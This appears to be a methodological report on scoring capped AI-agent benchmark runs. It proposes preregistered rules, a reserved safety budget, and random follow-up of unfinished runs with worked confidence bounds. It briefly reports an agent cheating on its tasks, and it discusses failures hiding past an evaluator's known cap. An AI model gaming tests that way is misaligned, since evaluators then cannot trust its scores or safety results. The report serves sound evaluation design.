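An evaluator who can't pay for hundreds of ten-hour runs can still finish a few, and a random few are enough to put a limit on the harm in the rest. One workable procedure separates the choice of a configuration from the check on its safety:

1. Before the first run, write down the caps, the rules for excluding or repeating a run, and the failures that would disqualify a configuration.
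2. Choose among the configurations on capped runs, leaving the unfinished cases out.
3. Test the winner for severe failures with money set aside for that purpose, and finish a random sample of its unfinished cases.
4. If a disqualifying failure turns up, reject the winner and test the runner-up.
5. Publish a record of every run, with the reason for each one that was capped, excluded or repeated.

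In the thousand-task example (980 tasks of 1 minute, 20 of 10 hours), capped passes for eight configurations take 157 hours. Finishing five of the winning configuration's long tasks adds about 50 hours. The total of 207 hours is less than the 216 hours one configuration needs for a full pass.

### Rules written before the first run

An evaluator who sets the rules after seeing the results can choose rules that give a welcome answer, whether deliberately or without noticing. The choice can change the result greatly. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on whether cheating counted as failure or success.

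The rules have to separate failures caused by the agent from failures caused by the test setup. If a server crashes, the evaluator learns nothing about the agent and can repeat the run. A timeout is usually the agent's fault and should stay in the results. *EverydayBench* (2026), which compares 23 agent configurations on 77 everyday digital tasks, excludes attempts interrupted by either kind of failure and retries until one run finishes without interruption. Suppose an agent times out on 80% of its attempts and passes 90% of those it finishes. Under this rule it scores 90%, although a single attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. *EverydayBench* allows 50 minutes per turn, so timeouts may be rare, and a count of retries for each configuration would show whether they matter.

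*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, has a better rule. An attempt that is still making no progress at the time limit counts as a failure once a person has checked it. Only infrastructure failures are excluded from the denominator, and none occurred in the benchmark's sixteen runs of 555 tasks.

Repeating runs can bias a score even when there are genuine reasons to repeat them. If a configuration passes 60% of the time, and the evaluator looks for faults only among its failures and repeats a quarter of them, its expected score rises to 66%. The evaluator therefore has to check passes as well as failures for faults, and do so for every configuration. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) repeats a run when the test setup decided the outcome, and reports the number of repeated, unmeasured and excluded runs for each configuration. In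 some of its email tasks, the hazard appears only after the agent writes to someone. If the agent never writes, the paper counts the run as the agent's own outcome, not as a fault in the test.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a test of an autonomous research agent, has the strictest rule of this kind. Its preregistration fixed the time limits, recorded a digital fingerprint of every file, and ruled out excluding or repeating any run after seeing its result. That was practical for five runs, but an evaluator with thousands will have server crashes and needs a rule for repeating the affected runs.

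An evaluator can fix the caps in advance by setting either a single number or a rule, such as "double the cap on unfinished tasks until at most 2% remain." The evaluator must apply the same rule to every configuration.

### A selection budget and a safety budget

When choosing between two systems, an evaluator can safely leave out the unfinished cases if the leader's margin in solved tasks is larger than the number of tasks its rival has left unfinished. If the margin is smaller, the evaluator should either finish a sample of the remaining cases for both systems or treat the two as tied.

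None of this shows that the winner is safe. A race on average scores usually ends before a rare failure appears, so safety testing needs its own budget. The evaluator has to set that budget aside before the race begins, or a close race will use it up. It should cover new cases as well as unfinished ones, because a configuration can also do harm in a run that takes a minute. A disqualifying failure should veto the configuration rather than lower its score, because no number of solved tasks should make up for it.

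*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) supports parts of this. The guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine governments and the European Union), recommends using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. It also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of test items and reporting results from another, for much the same reason that selection and safety need separate runs.

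Testing the runner-up after a veto adds another chance for an unsafe configuration to pass by luck. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs for one configuration. If the evaluator may test up to three and wants at most a 5% chance of passing any unsafe one, each needs about 4,100 clean runs.

### Finishing a random sample

Survey statisticians have the same problem with people who don't return a questionnaire. Posting the form again is cheap but may not help, and sending an interviewer to everyone costs too much. *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004, excerpted from their 1946 paper) recommends interviewing only a sample of the people who didn't reply, mainly to reduce the bias their absence causes. The US Census Bureau still uses this method in the American Community Survey. According to NORC, it tries post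 and telephone first, then draws a subsample of the households that haven't answered. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

A capped run corresponds to an unreturned questionnaire. Suppose n₁ of n cases finish and n₂ don't, and the evaluator draws m of the n₂ at random and runs them to the end. If the finished cases average y₁ and the followed-up ones average y₂, the estimate for the whole benchmark is

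(n₁·y₁ + n₂·y₂) / n.

Each followed-up case counts as n₂/m cases, so if the evaluator finishes m = 5 of the n₂ = 20 long tasks, each counts four times. If a configuration solves 700 of the 980 short tasks and two of the five long ones, its estimated score is (700 + 20 × 0.4)/1,000, or 70.8%. The same formula gives an estimated harm rate of 0.4% if none of the 980 short runs is harmful and one of the five long ones is.

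The estimate is right on average, whatever made those runs slow, but it is imprecise because it is based on only five runs. Suppose five of the 20 unfinished runs would end in harm, so the true rate is 0.5% of all tasks. The estimate would then be 0% in 19% of samples, 0.4% in 44%, 0.8% in 29% and higher in the remaining 7%. An upper limit on the rate is more useful for a safety decision than this estimate.

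If K of the 20 are harmful, the chance that five drawn at random are all clean is

C(20 − K, 5) / C(20, 5),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For K = 8 this is 5.1%, and for K = 9 it is 3.0%. Five clean runs therefore rule out nine or more harmful cases at 95% confidence, but not eight. If the 980 short runs were also clean, the worst case falls from 2% of all tasks to 0.8%.

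| Long tasks finished | Time | Most harmful cases if all are clean | Worst case over 1,000 tasks | Chance of missing all of 5 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 hours | 20 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 30 hours | 11 | 1.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 50 hours | 8 | 0.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 100 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 200 hours | 0 | 0% | 0% |

These limits apply only to the runs on this list. For similar tasks elsewhere, five clean long runs rule out only harm rates above 45% on long tasks, while 980 clean short runs rule out harm rates above 0.3% on short tasks. If long tasks make up 2% of the work, the overall limit is about 1.2%. Confidence in that figure is at least 90%, which allows for either of the two limits being wrong. Without the follow-up, the overall limit would be 2.3%.

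How many cases to finish depends on the goal. For the average score, the usual calculation compares a follow-up run with the new short tasks that the same money would buy. In this example, it supports finishing about one in 22 unfinished cases, or a single ten-hour run, assuming that results vary as much among long tasks as among all tasks. Only the safety question could justify more runs.

The method works only if the evaluator can resume each capped run from a saved state instead of restarting it, and if the followed-up runs end. Agents don't always meet these conditions. If one of the five runs is still going after 20 hours, the cautious choice is to count it as harmful. The estimate then allows for up to 12 harmful runs among the 20, for a worst case of 1.2%.

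The sample also has to be random. An evaluator who finishes the five runs that seem closest to done learns mostly about runs that were nearly done. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel make the same point about business surveys in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*. A random subsample of nonrespondents lets the agency state its sampling error. Otherwise, it is debatable whether the businesses that answered still form a probability sample.

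### When the supplier knows the rule

If a supplier knows that an evaluator ignores whatever happens after 10 minutes, failures may become concentrated after that point, even if nobody intends it. A developer who fixes the failures that appear in the capped results, version after version, will be left with the ones that don't appear there.

Random follow-up works regardless of how the failures got there, because the chance of missing them all depends only on how many there are and how many runs the evaluator finishes. If five of the 20 cases are harmful, a random sample of five misses all of them 19% of the time. A predictable choice, such as the first five on the list, misses them every time if they are all among the other fifteen. The evaluator should therefore draw the sample after the capped runs have ended.

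A sample of five still misses a single harmful case 75% of the time, and misses both of two harmful cases 55% of the time. Repeated submissions also weaken the check. If a supplier submits three versions, each with five harmful cases, there is a 48% chance that at least one version gets five clean follow-up runs. With ten follow-up runs per version, the chance falls to about 5%. An evaluator should therefore report how many versions it has tested.

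### Raising caps, scoring zeros and reading transcripts

There are three common alternatives to follow-up sampling.

| Option | Extra cost in the example | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap to ten hours for every run | 197 hours per configuration, 1,573 for eight | Money spent on agents that are stuck |
| Score unfinished runs as failures | None | Ability too low; later harm counted as no harm |
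| Have people read the 20 partial transcripts | 10 hours of reading at half an hour each | Harm after the cap goes unseen |
| Finish 5 at random | 50 hours | Misses five harmful cases 19% of the time |

*Raising the caps* is the best choice when the evaluator wants to know what a system can do at its most capable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests of frontier models at a range of token budgets. Around 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber challenges were solved only at 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon (here, the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens.

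According to AISI, a single run at the higher limit of 50 million tokens costs around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. But running 1,000 tasks with five repeats for eight configurations would cost about $400,000 at that average. More compute also doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

AISI lists as an open question whether lower-budget runs can predict performance at a high budget. Random follow-up gives a partial answer by estimating the average score at the higher cap with a quarter of the extra compute. It can't replace running every case to that cap when a single success matters. If an agent would complete only one of 20 dangerous tasks given enough time, a random sample of five will usually miss it.

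*Scoring unfinished runs as failures* uses no more of the budget, and it is the right score for a user who wouldn't wait any longer. But it understates ability and may badly misstate harm, because "unsolved" doesn't describe what the agent did. Scoring every unfinished run as harmful gives a valid upper limit of 2%, but it makes a slow, harmless configuration fail the safety test. Similarly, METR (2024) allows an evaluator who can't fix the fault behind a spurious failure to count the run as a success, so that any error overstates a dangerous ability rather than hiding it.

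Reading partial transcripts finds harm that has already happened and shows whether the task was hard or the run was broken. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study from AISI, lists software bugs and poorly adapted agents among the problems that a pass rate does not reveal. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends first checking that the logs contain everything relevant, then developing written criteria and validating them. But a partial transcript cannot show what the agent would have done after the run stopped, and a reviewer can easily mistake a quiet first ten minutes for a sign of safety.

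Reviewers can still improve the follow-up by flagging transcripts that look worrying. If they flag four of the 20, the evaluator can finish those four and four drawn at random from the other 16, which takes 80 hours. In the estimate of total harmful cases, each harmful flagged run counts as one and each harmful run from the random draw counts as four. If all eight runs are clean, up to seven harmful cases could remain at 95% confidence, compared with five if all eight had been drawn at random from the 20. Flagging therefore gives a weaker limit when no harm is found, but a better chance of finding harm if the reviewers pick out harmful runs better than chance.

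### What evaluators should disclose

Official guidance on these points is recent and incomplete. The US standards agency NIST published a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It covers objectives, running the tests, and analysis and reporting, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft also compares writing criteria down in advance to preregistration in science, according to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for software that records such commitments. The international network calls preregistration best practice, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for it.

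Two other papers have more detailed requirements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum for agents.

| Source | Limits | Exclusions and failures | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Reasoning effort and other settings | Settings tried and discarded, with reasons; full logs | Number of trials per item |
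| McCaslin and colleagues | Details of how testers drew out the model's abilities | No separate item | Number of runs, with uncertainty |
| METR (2024) | A token budget for each task | A summary of every run counted as failed | An appropriate number of runs |
| AISI | Scores at several budgets | Not covered | Reliability at each budget |
| *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* | Reasoning budget | Attempts separate from completions; severity of failures | Retries and repeated trials |

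Neither the network's document nor STREAM's summary checklist has a separate item for the number of runs that reached a cap or that the evaluator threw out, so an evaluator could follow either one and leave readers unable to work out δ. The network places agent evaluations outside its document's scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice and what an evaluator short of money should do first.

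Published results fall well short of even these requests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, the field for evaluation limits was always empty, and no benchmark had a link to a preregistration. These figures probably reflect the database as well as the evaluators, because Epoch AI and others do publish their limits. The difference between developers and outside evaluators is harder to attribute to the database. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields and outside evaluators filled in 16.6%.

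Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, but none fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

Poor records can make unfinished cases useless. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), two systems both failed on 28 prompts, and the records didn't show whether the tasks were too hard or the systems lacked something they needed.

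Good records can be simple. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a test of small coding agents, gives every run a code for how it ended: solved, completed but unsolved, out of tool calls, stopped at the five-minute limit, missing a submission, or interrupted. A rerun of an interrupted job gets its own row, so the original stays visible. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers, scores every configuration over the same 93 tasks and does not fill in missing measurements.

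For the thousand-task example, a few lines would be sufficient disclosure: "We set a cap of 10 minutes per run in advance. 980 runs finished and 20 reached the cap. After the last run ended, we drew five of the 20 at random and continued them to completion. None of the five was harmful, so we can say with 95% confidence that at most eight of the 20 are. We excluded no runs. We repeated three after server faults, including one that had passed. This was the second version we tested."
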